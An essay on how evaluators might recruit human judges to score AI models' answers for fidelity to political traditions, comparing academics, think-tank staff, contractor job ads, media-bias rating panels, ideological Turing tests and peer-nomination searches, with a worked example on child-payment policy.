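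The figures also show that few scholars of conservatism can be conservatives themselves, and some of those few are hard to find. For *Passing on the Right* (2016), the political scientists Jon Shields and Joshua Dunn interviewed 153 conservative professors in six disciplines in the social sciences and humanities. About a third had concealed their politics before getting tenure. Shields and Dunn, who are conservatives, nevertheless concluded that critics on the right exaggerate how badly universities treat conservatives. The one-third figure may not hold for conservative professors in general, because there is no register of them from which to draw a random sample.

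An evaluator who searches staff pages for openly conservative scholars will therefore find mostly senior ones, and many economists. If the evaluator plans to publish judges' names, a junior academic may agree to score answers as a "specialist in conservative thought" but not as a "conservative", and the evaluator has no right to insist on the second label.

### Whom a university-only search would miss

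An evaluator might fill a conservative panel with three professors: an economist, a political theorist and a lawyer. The economist will probably care about markets, the theorist about Burke and the lawyer about the constitution. Each represents a real strand of conservatism, but most people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 had no four-year degree, and many conservatives came to their views through a church, a family business or military service, without reading any theory. The professors may well respond to the child-payment prompt by discussing incentives and the limits of the state. They may not notice that the answer leaves out a mother who would like to stay at home, which a conservative outside the university might look for first.

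The Shields and Dunn interviews also predate most of the changes Trump brought to the Republican Party, so a scholar who formed their idea of conservatism before 2016 may misjudge what people who became conservatives later believe.

Socialism has a different shortage. In the 2006 survey by Gross and Simmons, almost 18% of social scientists identified as Marxists, so an evaluator could easily find Marxist professors. But Marxism is only one part of the socialist tradition. A search limited to universities could select only people who write about capital and class, and miss trade unionists, members of co-operatives, Christian socialists and councillors who have had to run a housing department. These groups are more likely to raise practical questions, such as who would repair public housing.

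Including former officials or journalists in the search adds practical knowledge but does little to broaden the range of educational backgrounds, since most of them have degrees too. An evaluator who wants adherents without academic credentials has to find them another way.

### Think-tank staff

A think tank is an organisation that researches policy and tries to get its proposals adopted. Its staff have two advantages over professors when judging answers about bills and budgets. They usually know the details of current policy, including what the last three versions of a proposal contained. They also publish often, so the evaluator can read their opinions before hiring them.

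A dispute about child payments shows how useful that record can be. In February 2021 Mitt Romney, then a Republican senator, proposed paying parents $350 a month for each child under six. Samuel Hammond and Robert Orr of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, published a conservative case for such an allowance. Scott Winship of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, soon published a conservative case against it. An evaluator who hired from only one side could have predicted much of the panel's verdict from the judges' articles. Hiring from both sides would give the panel judges who know the evidence and have already had to answer each other.

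The same record makes these judges less independent. Someone who has spent a year attacking child allowances has a professional reason to conclude that a conservative answer should oppose them. Scoring the argument separately from the conclusion helps, as does not assigning judges prompts about proposals they have campaigned on.

Think tanks differ in how far they let staff disagree. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, expects its staff to take the same position in public. The American Enterprise Institute takes no institutional positions and lets its scholars disagree with each other. A Heritage analyst's verdict may therefore reflect Heritage's position rather than the analyst's own, and three Heritage analysts may provide no more independent judgment than one. The evaluator should ask candidates whether their employer has a position on the topics in the prompts, and whether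 they could publish a mark that contradicted it.

Closeness to a party creates a similar pressure. Heritage led the writing of *Mandate for Leadership* (2023), a detailed programme for the next conservative president, and think-tank staff often move into government when their side wins. A judge who hopes for a post may hesitate to call the party leader's policy unconservative, even when it plainly conflicts with what the party said ten years earlier. Tenured professors have less to fear from making that judgement.

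Funding gets the most public attention. In May 2026 the conservative news site The Daily Signal examined three groups that advise Anthropic: the Future of Free Speech at Vanderbilt University, the Collective Intelligence Project, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank that works on technology policy. Anthropic had announced that it was working with them on a review of how its models handle freedom of expression, including political conversations. The groups advise on model behaviour in general, and the announcement does not describe anyone scoring answers for fidelity to conservatism.

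*AI Claims Political Neutrality* (Lucas, 2026) reports that the Foundation for American Innovation received $1.7 million in 2024 from the Packard Foundation, which mostly funds environmental and birth-control projects, and $976,000 from Coefficient Giving, whose main backer is a large donor to Democrats. Two conservative foundations, Bradley and Scaife, had each given it more than $300,000 a year. Its president, Zach Graves, replied that no single funder supplies more than 10% of its revenue and that its work shapes donors' thinking, not the reverse.

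The report gives no example of the think tank changing a position to please a donor, so it shows only that influence was possible. Graves also pointed out that both parties are divided over AI policy. A reliably right-of-centre organisation may therefore be a weak guide to what conservatives think about AI, and an even weaker guide to what they think about child payments, which are outside its field.

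Lucas also reported that two funders of the Collective Intelligence Project, the Omidyar Network and the Ford Foundation, had bought shares in Anthropic. This is a more specific concern than a donor's general politics, because a judge whose employer depends on a shareholder in the company being tested has a reason to favor that company's model. A good disclosure form would include a direct question about this.

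### Measuring where a think tank stands

An evaluator who does not want to rely on a think tank's own label can measure its position by who cites it. The economists Tim Groseclose and Jeffrey Milyo did this in *A Measure of Media Bias* (2005), as a step towards measuring newspapers. They began with the scores Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group, gives members of Congress for their votes, from 0 for the most conservative record to 100 for the most liberal. They then counted which think tanks and pressure groups each member cited in speeches. In the simplest version, an organisation's position is the average score of the members who cited it.

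If three members with scores of 10, 20 and 30 each cite an organisation once, its position is their average, 20. If the member who scores 10 cites it eight more times, the average over all eleven citations drops to about 13, although the organisation has not changed.

The American Civil Liberties Union, which most Americans place firmly on the left, came out near the middle of the scale. This was because it had opposed a law restricting campaign finance, and Republicans who also opposed the law often quoted it. One of them, Senator Mitch McConnell, accounted for more than an eighth of all its citations.

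The method is still useful for spotting an organisation whose label is badly out of date, if the evaluator checks what the citations were about. It places organisations only within the range of opinion in Congress, though, so it is of little use for socialism. A socialist think tank that few members cite would get an unstable position or none. The method also measures how far left or right an organisation is rather than which tradition it belongs to, so a free-market think tank and one that campaigns for family payments might have the same score but disagree about every answer on the child-payment bill.

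### Mercor's politics experts

A recruiter can test what candidates know instead of trusting an employer's choice. In late 2025 Mercor, a company that finds skilled contractors for AI laboratories, advertised for a "Conservative Politics Expert" and a "Liberal Politics Expert" to help an unnamed laboratory evaluate and refine its models. Job boards often shorten or reword the advertisements they carry, and the comparison below uses the copies on one board, Citizen Remote, which labels both as summaries.

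| | Conservative expert | Liberal expert |
|---|---|---|
| People sought | Professionals "deeply engaged in conservative politics" | Professionals "deeply engaged in progressive politics" |
| Knowledge | Conservative theory, historical movements and intellectual traditions | Liberal theory, social movements and "cultural reasoning frameworks" |
| Occupations named | None | Political scientists, sociologists, historians, journalists, public intellectuals and others |
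| Framings to identify | Progressive or left-leaning | Right-leaning or reactionary |
| Screening | CV or portfolio, short writing exercise, talk with the hiring team | The same |

The missing occupations probably don't show that Mercor wanted scholars for one side and activists for the other. A different copy of the conservative text, Mercor's *Political Analyst*, lists almost the same preferred backgrounds as Mercor's *Liberal Politics Expert*, including political science, history and journalism. Citizen Remote may have left the missing occupations out of its summary.

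The fuller conservative advertisement has its own oddity, a preference for academics or independent thinkers "with a focus on liberal perspectives". The phrase also appears in a shorter version, Mercor's *Conservative Politics Expert Analyst*. It was probably left over by mistake from the liberal advertisement, though it could be deliberate, since knowing liberal arguments would help someone whose job is to notice liberal framings.

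Neither advertisement requires the expert to be a conservative or a liberal. A reporter who has covered the Republican Party for twenty years is "deeply engaged in conservative politics" but may never have voted for it. The laboratory could therefore end up with representatives, specialists or a mixture, and would need to know which before calling the results a conservative verdict. The liberal advertisement also uses "liberal" and "progressive" almost interchangeably, which is common in American speech but leaves out liberals who distrust both progressives and a large state.

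The instruction to look for framings from the other side is a more serious problem. The slogan-filled reply about child payments contains no progressive framing, so a conservative expert looking for left-leaning assumptions might pass it. The advertisements also include a request for accurate and coherent representation, which would cover the problem of slogans, so whether experts would catch such a reply depends largely on the instructions they received after they were hired.

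The screening seems to have been light. According to the fuller copy of the liberal advertisement, the whole application takes 20 to 30 minutes. Another version, Mercor's *Liberal Politics Expert Analyst*, also mentions an interview with an AI system. Half an hour is long enough to see whether someone can write and reason clearly, but too short to find out whether they know more than one strand of a tradition. The advertisements don't specify who marks the writing exercise, and a marker who knows only free-market conservatism may take a good argument for child payments as a sign that the candidate has misunderstood the subject.

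There appears to have been no matching advertisement for a socialist. Some socialists could have applied for the liberal post, but its holder has to represent liberal ideas, and liberals and socialists disagree about basic matters such as who should own housing. A laboratory with only these two kinds of expert would have nobody to object if a model described socialism as liberalism with higher taxes.

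Mercor did advertise for a "Political Bias Expert", a role closer to that of a neutral judge. The advertisement, on the same board, compares the ideal candidate to Galileo and asks for "contrarian intellectuals" and people with doctorates in the social sciences. Another copy, Mercor's *Political bias analyst*, dates from 4 October 2025 and offers $60 to $70 an hour. Someone chosen for defying consensus could treat a widely accepted answer as groupthink, though courage may be a good quality in a judge. Checking whether candidates judge answers consistently when the parties in a prompt are swapped would test their neutrality better than looking for a contrarian record.

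### Examinations and trial tasks

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, screened its experts more thoroughly for *Xpertbench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,346 professional tasks in fields such as finance, law, medicine and the humanities. It found them through direct registration, outside suppliers and referrals by colleagues. All had at least three years of practical experience, and about 61% had ties to leading Chinese universities. Together they held 183 legal qualifications and 163 medical licences.

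These credentials were only the first requirement. Each expert then sat an examination in their field and completed a trial task under the same instructions as the real work. At least one senior specialist reviewed the trial and either returned poor work for revision or rejected it. For choosing political judges, the trial is a better idea than the examination because it tests the job itself. A professor may know a great deal about liberalism and still ignore the rubric, or mark every answer 3 out of 5 to be safe.

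*Xpertbench* also made the job easier to examine by keeping only tasks with clear criteria for success, excluding those that rested on subjective preference, and breaking each rubric into points that an expert could mark true or false. Much of a fidelity rubric could be written this way, including points such as "the answer names a principle that socialists hold" and "the answer attributes the programme to the right author". But "the answer ranks equality and workers' control correctly" would not qualify, and a panel that dropped it would avoid the question on which socialists most need judges.

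Senior review is also riskier in politics than in medicine, where a senior doctor who rejects a candidate's trial work over a wrong dose can point to the evidence. A senior conservative who rejects trial work because the candidate treated child payments as acceptable may just be keeping out a rival strand of conservatism. The evaluator could use two reviewers from different strands and reject a candidate only when both object to the candidate's competence.

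An evaluator can test candidates fairly by planting errors in sample answers. The evaluator could take twenty sound answers about socialism and housing and damage ten of them in known ways. One might credit Engels with a programme he attacked, another might attribute a co-operative argument to supporters of state ownership, and a third might contradict its own premise. Candidates then judge whether each answer is sound, without knowing how many contain errors. Someone who guesses has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right, so 15 would be a reasonable pass mark. Because the evaluator made the errors, the test can be marked without agreement on which form of socialism is best.

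Other contractors test their reviewers too. Turing's advertisement for a *Domain Expert Reviewer* to review work on politics asks applicants to complete an assessment before the company contacts them. But an assessment is only as good as its answer key, and a recruiter who writes the key without help decides which answers are correct before any expert has been chosen.

### Two scholars and a world of shapes

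Sometimes the evaluators are also the judges. Asghari and Biały, in *Triangles, Justice, and AI*, tested whether language models could apply the theories of the American philosophers John Rawls and Robert Nozick. Rawls held that inequalities are unjust unless there is fair equality of opportunity and the inequalities benefit the worst off. Nozick held that any distribution of property, however unequal, is just if people acquired and exchanged the property without violating anyone's rights.

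The prompt described a world of thinking geometric shapes. Shapes with fewer angles find it easier to join the Highest Council, and no shape chooses how many angles it has. Each model had to explain what would make this world just according to Rawls, and then according to Nozick. The scenario was new, so a model could not just repeat an essay from its training data.

Asghari and Biały graded the replies themselves, as they would grade students, against their own understanding of the two philosophers, supported by the texts. They looked for recall of the theory, application to the shapes and reflection on the answer. Of seven models from late 2024, all since overtaken, only Alibaba's QwQ-32B-preview did well on all three for both philosophers. Two small models failed on Nozick, and one of them attributed to him Rawls's principle of doing the best for the worst off.

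Any competent reader can confirm that mistake from the books, so the scholars need no authority here beyond their knowledge. Other grades involve more judgement. The scholars praised QwQ's answer on Nozick, which concluded that the system would be just if the shapes' "initial acquisition of angle counts was just". But Nozick's principle of acquisition is about property. The shapes are born with their angles, and Nozick thought people are entitled to their natural talents without having to acquire them justly. Another scholar might have taken marks off for this, or accepted it as a reasonable way to fit the theory to a strange case.

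Asghari and Biały report no second set of grades from outside the project, so readers cannot tell how much a different pair of scholars would have changed the results. They acknowledge that a conversational style can make an answer seem more thoughtful, and they note that interpreters of Rawls have presented him both as a defender of the welfare state and as an ally of free-market economics. If experts can disagree this much about one author, they will disagree more about a tradition with thousands of authors and no main book to consult.

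Having two scholars grade by hand is a sensible start for an exploratory test of this size. A larger evaluation could keep their method, add a third scholar who hasn't seen the grades, and have each grader cite a passage whenever a mark depends on what the philosopher wrote.

### What each credential proves

A credential is evidence about a particular ability, and an evaluator can usually fill the gap it leaves with one inexpensive check.

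| Credential | What it proves | What it does not prove | Check to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| University post in the study of the tradition | Command of its texts and history | Fluency in what adherents say now | An imitation game, or recent fieldwork |
| University post held by an adherent | The same knowledge, plus experience of belonging | Familiarity with strands outside the university | Ask for the best case for a rival strand |
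| Think-tank post | Knowledge of current policy and a public record | Freedom to contradict an employer, donor or party | A published example of disagreement |
| Portfolio and writing exercise | Clear argument and writing | Breadth of knowledge or consistent marking | A trial task with the real rubric |
| Passed examination | The knowledge its answer key covers | Good judgement where adherents disagree | Written reasons for marks on disputed answers |

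Combining credentials in one judge adds less than it seems to. A professor with a think-tank fellowship and a high examination score may have earned all three by studying the same strand of conservatism. For the housing panel, the evaluator would do better to choose one historian who knows the texts, one researcher who has recently worked among socialists and one policy analyst who has run or studied public housing. All three should judge the same twenty planted answers.

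That would fill the specialists' seats but not the other three, because no university, think tank or examiner can establish that socialists accept someone as speaking for them.

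## Choosing by self-identification or peer nomination

An evaluator can look for the housing panel's three representatives by self-identification, which means asking people whether they are socialists and accepting their answer, or by peer nomination, which means asking socialists whose judgement they trust. Most research on self-applied labels concerns American conservatives and liberals, whom survey researchers have counted since the 1970s.

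### What a self-applied label measures

People can call themselves conservative and hold few conservative opinions. The political scientists Christopher Ellis and James Stimson (2012), in *Conflicted Conservatism*, estimate that roughly a third of self-identified conservatives in the United States are "conflicted conservatives," who hold liberal views on both economic and cultural matters. "Constrained conservatives," who hold conservative views on both, are nearly always the smaller group. The Monkey Cage's *The Multiple Meanings of “Conservative”* (2010) lists a third type from Ellis and Stimson's work, "moral conservatives," and notes that many Americans associate the word "conservative" with religion. Claassen, Tucker and Smith (2015), in *Ideological Labels in America*, compared people's positions on 14 issues with the labels they gave those positions, and also found this conflict in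 over 30% of Americans.

If an evaluator drew six self-described conservatives at random, two would on average be conflicted, and the chance of drawing three or more conflicted people would be about one in three. Half of the panel could be people who want higher spending on welfare and fewer limits on abortion, and they might well approve a chatbot's answer that conservatism supports both.

Ignorance of political vocabulary doesn't explain the pattern. Ellis and Stimson point out that people who misunderstood the labels would misapply both, yet almost no self-described liberals hold conservative views on the issues. Some people seem to call themselves conservative because they think of their traditional religious habits as conservative. Others "like the word," as Ellis explained in Truthout's *America Not as Politically Conservative as You Think*.

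Yeung and Quek (2024), in *Self-reported political ideology*, measured how much the words "liberal" and "conservative" affect people's answers. They surveyed 3,828 Americans and asked one group the standard question, which uses a seven-point scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative. Another group saw the same scale with textbook definitions in place of the two labels. Without the labels, the most common answer among both Democrats and Republicans moved to the middle, and the correlation between ideology and party fell from 0.58 to 0.26. Much of what the standard question measures is therefore loyalty to a side. The definitions may have caused some of the change, though. The conservative end of the scale combined traditional values with as little government intervention as possible, so a conservative who wants the state to pay parents had no obvious point on the scale to choose.

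A harsher view is that most people have no ideology for a label to describe. Donald Kinder and Nathan Kalmoe argue this about ordinary Americans in *Neither Liberal nor Conservative*, as the political scientist Philip Converse did in 1964. Lee Drutman's review in Washington Monthly gives the book's estimate that about 17% of voters think about politics in ideological terms. It also reports that between 1972 and 2012 about half of Americans called themselves neither liberal nor conservative, with an average of 27.5% declining to place themselves on the scale and another 24.5% choosing "moderate". Peter Levine, in *Are Americans ‘innocent of ideology’?*, adds that the average correlation between people's opinions on different issues was 0.16. At that level, people's opinions on one issue account for less than 3% of the variation in their opinions on another.

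Kalmoe later put the share somewhat higher, finding in *Uses & Abuses of Ideology in Political Psychology* (2018) that only the most politically knowledgeable 20–30% of citizens had coherent and stable ideologies. Wattenberg counted more in *The Changing Nature of Mass Belief Systems* (2019). He looked at what survey respondents said they liked and disliked about the parties and candidates, and classed them as having a developed belief system if they used ideas such as liberalism or the scope of government, or mentioned at least three distinct policies. That share rose from 23% in 1980 to 42% in 2012, then slipped to 38% in 2016. People who qualified only by mentioning policies made up 9 points of the 2016 figure, and Kinder and Kalmoe might not have counted them. Without them, the 2016 share is 29%, still well above 17%.

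Levine doubts that "innocent" is the right word for everyone else, because surveys mostly ask about issues on which the two parties disagree, and people's views on race or religion also contain political ideas. This is a fair objection to a theory of the public, but it doesn't help an evaluator much, because scoring a chatbot's answer about child payments requires someone who can connect a principle to a bill. On any of these estimates, most people who call themselves conservative may struggle to do that.

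They may still know what other conservatives expect of them. In *How Norms Shape the Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, Groenendyk, Kimbrough and Pickup (2022) asked self-identified liberals and conservatives how much others in their group would approve if they voted for a candidate with a given policy. Respondents earned $2 if their answer on a randomly chosen issue matched the most common answer in their group, which gave them a reason to report the group's view rather than their own. They were also asked for their own view of each policy. A majority of each group knowingly disagreed with their group's view on at least one issue.

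An evaluator could use the same game to screen candidates. A conservative who favours gun control but correctly predicts that most conservatives don't could be a good judge, while one who assumes that all conservatives share their opinion could be a poor one. However, the game rewards knowledge of the majority view, so it can't show whether a candidate understands a smaller strand of the movement. When the researchers asked about group expectations first, people's reported opinions moved towards those expectations, so a recruitment form should ask candidates for their own views before it asks what their movement thinks.

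Whether a judge belongs to the tradition seems to matter very little for deciding if an answer leans left or right. In *A political spectrograph* (Sabin-Miller, McGrath and Eisenberg, 2025), 508 Americans, a sample matched to the population, each placed 30 of 68 political statements on a 100-point scale from liberal to conservative. On average, respondents of every political leaning put the statements in about the same places, and telling them the speaker's party made little difference.

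Individual ratings varied a lot, though. The standard deviation of the ratings for a typical statement was almost 20 points, while only about 16 points separated "somewhat" from "very" conservative. The average rating from three randomly chosen raters would have a standard error of about 11 points, compared with about 4 for 25 raters. To measure lean, an evaluator should spend money on more raters before considering their politics.

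### Media raters who recruit by declared politics

Two American companies that rate news outlets, Ad Fontes Media and AllSides, use self-identification to assemble their panels. They rate which way a text leans and don't test fidelity, but they show how an evaluator can build a panel from people's declared politics.

Ad Fontes had 40 active analysts in July 2026. In *Content Analysis Methodology Paper*, Otero, Heldebrandt and colleagues describe how the company chooses them. Applicants must have some education beyond high school, and the company prefers at least a bachelor's degree. Most of its analysts have a bachelor's degree, and half have finished a graduate programme. Applicants also take a reading test and state their political position overall and on 23 topics, such as abortion, gun rights and taxation. The company classes them as left, centre or right, relying heavily on how they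 see themselves. It checks this against public quizzes and also asks analysts to classify their colleagues.

New analysts train for 30 to 35 hours. Three analysts, one from each group, read each article and score its bias from −42 (left) to +42 (right) and its reliability from 0 to 64. If their scores are within eight points of each other on both scales, the company averages them. Otherwise, the analysts explain their reasoning and may change their scores. If the scores are still too far apart, a second panel takes over.

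The three groups guarantee that an analyst on the right reads everything. But the education requirement excludes many voters who share that analyst's politics, just as a search limited to universities would. The company also defines its political scale by the positions of current elected officials, so an article defending free trade moves on the scale when Republican leaders start supporting tariffs.

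The analysts' scores also affect the ratings of articles they haven't read, because Ad Fontes trained a model on more than 70,000 human-rated items. The model now rates about 150,000 articles a day, and on average its scores fall within about four points of the analysts'. Otero and colleagues consider this accurate because the standard deviation between analysts is about three points. As with gold labels, comparing the model with the analysts can't reveal a mistake the analysts share.

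AllSides uses a panel of six to nine people, with equal numbers from the left, centre and right, who rate their own politics with a quiz. Panellists first review an outlet alone, then discuss it, and finally each rate it from −6 to +6. The company averages the ratings within each political group and then averages the three results, so a larger group has no extra weight. Panellists may replace the result if they all agree on another number. AllSides avoids a formal rubric, arguing that fixed weights introduce their own bias. It also admits that a panel might include a traditionalist conservative but no libertarian.

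The company considers these reviews alongside its Blind Bias Surveys, in which members of the public rate content without seeing the outlet's name. Hiding the name is sensible because a reader who knows that an article comes from Fox News may rate the outlet instead of the article. Staff can also use the public's ratings to notice when their own judgement has drifted. AllSides weighs all its evidence before settling on a rating, so the public's ratings don't automatically override the staff's.

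AllSides (2026) describes a quicker version of the staff review, in which six reviewers, two from each group, score a random sample of 15 headlines and seven full articles without discussing them. The first publication reviewed this way was The Bulwark, which was founded by conservative opponents of Donald Trump. AllSides had rated it Lean Right, but the six reviewers moved it to Left, with a score of −3.57. Both reviewers on the right agreed with that category.

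The new rating may accurately describe where The Bulwark stood in American politics in December 2025, but it does not show whether its arguments are conservative. A conservative could write an article attacking a Republican president for ignoring the constitution, and the article would still look left-leaning on a scale built around the two parties.

AI researchers have nevertheless adopted AllSides labels as a standard. In *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, Chatterjee (2026) uses the labels on 9,830 articles as an "expert human baseline" and scores language models by how well they reproduce them. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 50 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed and wrong labels. After further training on AllSides labels, it scored 72.

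AllSides makes a more modest claim for its ratings, saying that there is no "accurate" measure of media bias. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Bias Busters* (2025) quotes an AllSides editor describing the team as "a bunch of normies", and reports that few of the staff have journalism degrees and that the company regularly quizzes them about their politics. This doesn't make the labels bad, and a panel of ordinary people may be the right choice for measuring how articles look to ordinary people. But people reading a paper about AI probably won't expect "expert" to mean an ordinary person.

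Chatterjee's results also suggest that the labels partly measure how positive an article is about Trump or the Republican Party. More positive articles tended to get labels further to the right, from both the human staff and the models. Two models that had received no training on the labels exaggerated such effects two- to threefold. This tendency may be harmless when placing news articles, but it would be a serious fault in a test of fidelity, because an answer can praise a Republican politician and misstate conservatism throughout.

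### Whether members can spot an impostor

The usual reason for putting members of a political tradition on a panel is that they should be able to recognize fellow members. In 2019, Adam Mastroianni, Jason Dana and Kris Nichols tested this with 1,648 Democrats and Republicans, using a written form of the ideological Turing test. Mastroianni later published the results on the blog Experimental History as *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*.

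First, 902 people each wrote at least 100 words beginning either "I'm a REPUBLICAN because" or "I'm a DEMOCRAT because". The researchers assigned the openings at random, so about half of the writers had to pose as members of the other party. Writers earned a bonus if most readers believed them. The researchers removed a few statements that were unintelligible, copied from the internet or written for the wrong prompt. Then 746 other partisans each read 16 statements, some real and some fake, from both parties, and guessed which were real. They could earn up to $4 for correct guesses.

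Democrats could not tell real Democrats from Republicans posing as Democrats, and Republicans did no better with their own side. The researchers measured this with d-prime, a statistic that separates the ability to detect a difference from a general habit of saying "real":

d-prime = z(share of real statements called real) − z(share of fake statements called real)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A reader who calls 69% of the real statements and 31% of the fakes real has a d-prime of about 1. A reader who calls the same percentage of both real has a d-prime of 0, however trusting or suspicious they are. Readers from both parties scored close to 0 on every kind of statement, and most were too trusting. Democrats were more suspicious of statements attributed to Republicans, but they doubted the real ones as much as the fakes.

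Republican and Democratic readers were no better at sorting their own party's statements than the other party's. Strong partisans did no better than weak ones. Age, race, gender, education and the politics of people's surroundings never changed performance by more than five percentage points. Readers felt surest when they thought a statement was real, whether or not it was, so their confidence didn't show whether they were right. Giving extra weight to the most confident members of a panel would not help an evaluator on a task like this.

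The fakes differed somehow from the real statements. One statistical model sorted them correctly about 70% of the time, and a later one that used a language model did better. Many other methods failed, and GPT-4, tested in May 2024, judged statements to be real even more often than the human readers did. The successful models may have relied on writing habits unrelated to politics. One reader who tried the test online said they trusted a statement because it was long and rambling and included a local anecdote.

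An evaluator who wants to find the rare member with this skill should retest the high scorers with new statements and keep only those who score highly again. A reader who guesses has about a 4% chance of getting 12 or more of 16 right, so if all 746 readers guessed, nearly 30 would appear to be experts.

The experiment is weaker evidence about longer or more thorough tests. Anyone who follows the news can list a few reasons for being Republican. LessWrong's *Ideological Turing Tests* quotes Bryan Caplan's original proposal, in which readers question the impostor and five genuine believers for an hour before voting. An hour of questions about child payments would expose people who know only the slogans. The subject may matter too. Mastroianni mentions a study by Mike Yeomans in which people were bad at posing as supporters or opponents of Barack Obama's healthcare law.

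Other experiments had results roughly similar to those of the large one. In *The ideological turing test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) asked 1,200 people in Britain to give reasons for both sides of three disputes. An imitated argument passed if people who held that view agreed with it at least as much as with arguments from their own side. Mutual understanding was high on all three topics. Participants whose arguments passed were also less likely to call their opponents ignorant, immoral or irrational. These results give some support to using outsiders as specialist judges, and suggest asking them what they think of the people whose tradition they study.

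Bet On It's *A Hawk-Dove Ideological Turing Test* recounts a 1972 experiment in which students for and against the Vietnam War wrote statements for both sides. Supporters of the war rejected 16 of 40 pro-war statements written by opponents, usually because they found them too extreme, but they also rejected 11 of 40 written by fellow supporters. Opponents of the war rejected 9 of 40 imitated anti-war statements and 8 of 40 genuine ones. The supporters had some ability to notice a caricature, but as judges of authenticity they would have rejected more than a quarter of what their own side wrote.

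Members may still be useful judges of fidelity despite these results. If a Democrat accurately states Republican beliefs and a Republican thinks a fellow Republican wrote the statement, the Republican is wrong about the author but right that the statement is faithful. Judges should therefore score an answer's content, not whether a "real conservative" could have written it.

These results make it less impressive for a model to write answers that conservative judges cannot tell from those of real conservatives, because people online did as well for a small bonus. Before running such a test, the evaluator should have some liberals write conservative answers and mix them in. If the judges cannot pick out the liberals' answers, the test is too easy to show much about the model.

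### Asking members whom they trust

Declaring that one is a socialist takes no one else's agreement. Peer nomination adds that agreement, and so comes closer to Wendy Salkin's condition that a group would authorise the person who speaks for it. Ad Fontes applies a little of the idea when its analysts classify each other, but only to people whom the company has already hired. A full search works like this:

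1. Write the question. "Who speaks for conservatism?" will produce famous names. A better version is "Whose judgement would you trust on what conservatism implies for family policy, even when you dislike the conclusion?"
2. Choose the starting names. These people nominate others but cannot sit on the panel themselves, since otherwise the evaluator would be picking judges directly.
3. Ask each of them for five names, excluding their own.
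4. Contact everyone whom at least two people have named, and ask them the same question.
5. Repeat until a round brings in no more than one new person with two nominations. Fix this stopping rule in advance, so that nobody can end the search when a favourite is ahead.
6. Invite the people with the most nominations.

Sociologists call this kind of search snowball sampling. It can find people whom no staff page lists, but it finds them through acquaintances, so the results depend heavily on the starting names.

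Suppose an evaluator wants six conservatives to judge answers about child payments and starts with three fellows of a free-market think tank. The fellows make 15 nominations, and five people receive at least two. Those five make 25 more nominations, which bring in another four people. These four make 20 more, which bring in only one new person, so the search stops after 12 people have made 60 nominations. A colleague runs the same search starting with three editors of a magazine for religious and family-minded conservatives, and it also stops after 12 people have made 60 nominations.

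The first two columns of figures show how often each search named the leading candidates. The other two come from a later step.

| Candidate | Named in think-tank search | Named in magazine search | Accepted by think-tank circle (of 12) | Accepted by magazine circle (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hale | 10 | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| Brandt | 9 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Osei | 8 | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| Lindqvist | 6 | 0 | 8 | 7 |
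| Carver | 6 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Moreno | 5 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| Whitcomb | 1 | 10 | 3 | 11 |
| Doyle | 1 | 9 | 7 | 10 |
| Abara | 1 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Fenn | 0 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| Kessler | 0 | 6 | 5 | 9 |

The think-tank search produces a panel of Hale, Brandt, Osei, Lindqvist, Carver and Moreno. The magazine search produces Whitcomb, Doyle, Abara, Fenn, Kessler and Moreno. Only Moreno is on both. If a chatbot says that a conservative should support the child payment because it lets a parent stay at home, the first panel might vote five to one against calling the answer faithful, and the second five to one in favour. Each evaluator could truthfully report that conservatives had chosen the judges.

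Neither search was careless. When the think-tank search reached Moreno, he named Whitcomb, Doyle and Abara, but nobody else in that search did. To keep the work manageable, the evaluator contacted only people with two nominations, so the search never reached the magazine's circle.

Requiring nominations from both circles would not solve the problem. If one from each were enough, Moreno, Hale, Osei, Whitcomb, Doyle and Abara would qualify. But Moreno made every nomination that crossed from one circle to the other, so this rule would let him choose the other five. If two from each were required, he would be the only judge.

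A better method is to show all 11 names to every participant and ask whom they would accept as a fair judge, including people they would never have thought to name. The last two columns give the answers. If a judge needs acceptance from at least half of each circle, the panel is Osei, Lindqvist, Moreno, Doyle and Abara. They might split three to two on the child-payment answer. Neither circle can now dismiss the panel as its rivals' friends, and such a split would show readers the disagreement among conservatives that each original panel largely hid.

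This rule excludes Hale and Whitcomb, whom their own circles named most often. They may be the clearest exponents of their strands, and their opponents may reject them for that reason. A rule that rewards acceptability can also favour people who have avoided saying anything controversial. The evaluator could add one seat for each circle's first choice, which would restore Hale and Whitcomb and bring the panel to seven.

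It also misses conservatives whom neither circle knows. A pastor who runs a food bank, or a county official who has managed a benefits office, could be an excellent judge of the child-payment answer without having met anyone at a think tank or a magazine. More starting circles would help, but if each can veto a candidate, there may soon be nobody left. With three circles, requiring acceptance by any two is more workable.

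Self-identification can help find people to ask for nominations. An evaluator could take survey respondents who call themselves conservative, use the matching game to drop those who don't know what other conservatives think, and draw one of the starting groups of nominators at random from the rest. Some will nominate television hosts, but others may nominate the pastor.

For the housing panel, the searches might start from a tenants' union, a federation of housing co-operatives and a group of socialist councillors. Each circle could supply one representative if at least one of the other two accepts the choice. Socialists who belong to no organisation would still depend on the people drawn by lot to represent them.

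## Handling disputes within a movement over who may speak for it

The two circles of conservatives in the child-payment search agreed to consider each other's candidates, but factions in a real movement may refuse. They publish rival accounts of what the tradition holds, withdraw endorsements or push people out of their jobs. An evaluator who looks for judges during such a fight will hear conflicting answers about who counts as an adherent.

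### Two conservative manifestos

*National Conservatism* (Chamberlain, DeMuth and colleagues, 2022) sets out ten principles on behalf of the Edmund Burke Foundation, whose chairman is the Israeli American philosopher Yoram Hazony. About 70 people signed it, several of them European. In July 2023 another group answered with ten principles of "Freedom Conservatism", which the Goldwater Institute's *Goldwater Affirms Timeless Principles of ‘Freedom Conservatism’* (2023) reprints. The group's main organiser was Avik Roy, who runs a free-market think tank.

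The two groups disagree substantially. The National Conservatives want public life rooted in Christianity wherever Christians are a majority, and much more restrictive immigration policies, possibly including a moratorium. The Freedom Conservatives emphasise freedom of conscience and call immigration a principal driver of American prosperity. Both groups endorse free enterprise, but the National Conservatives add that the free market "cannot be absolute".

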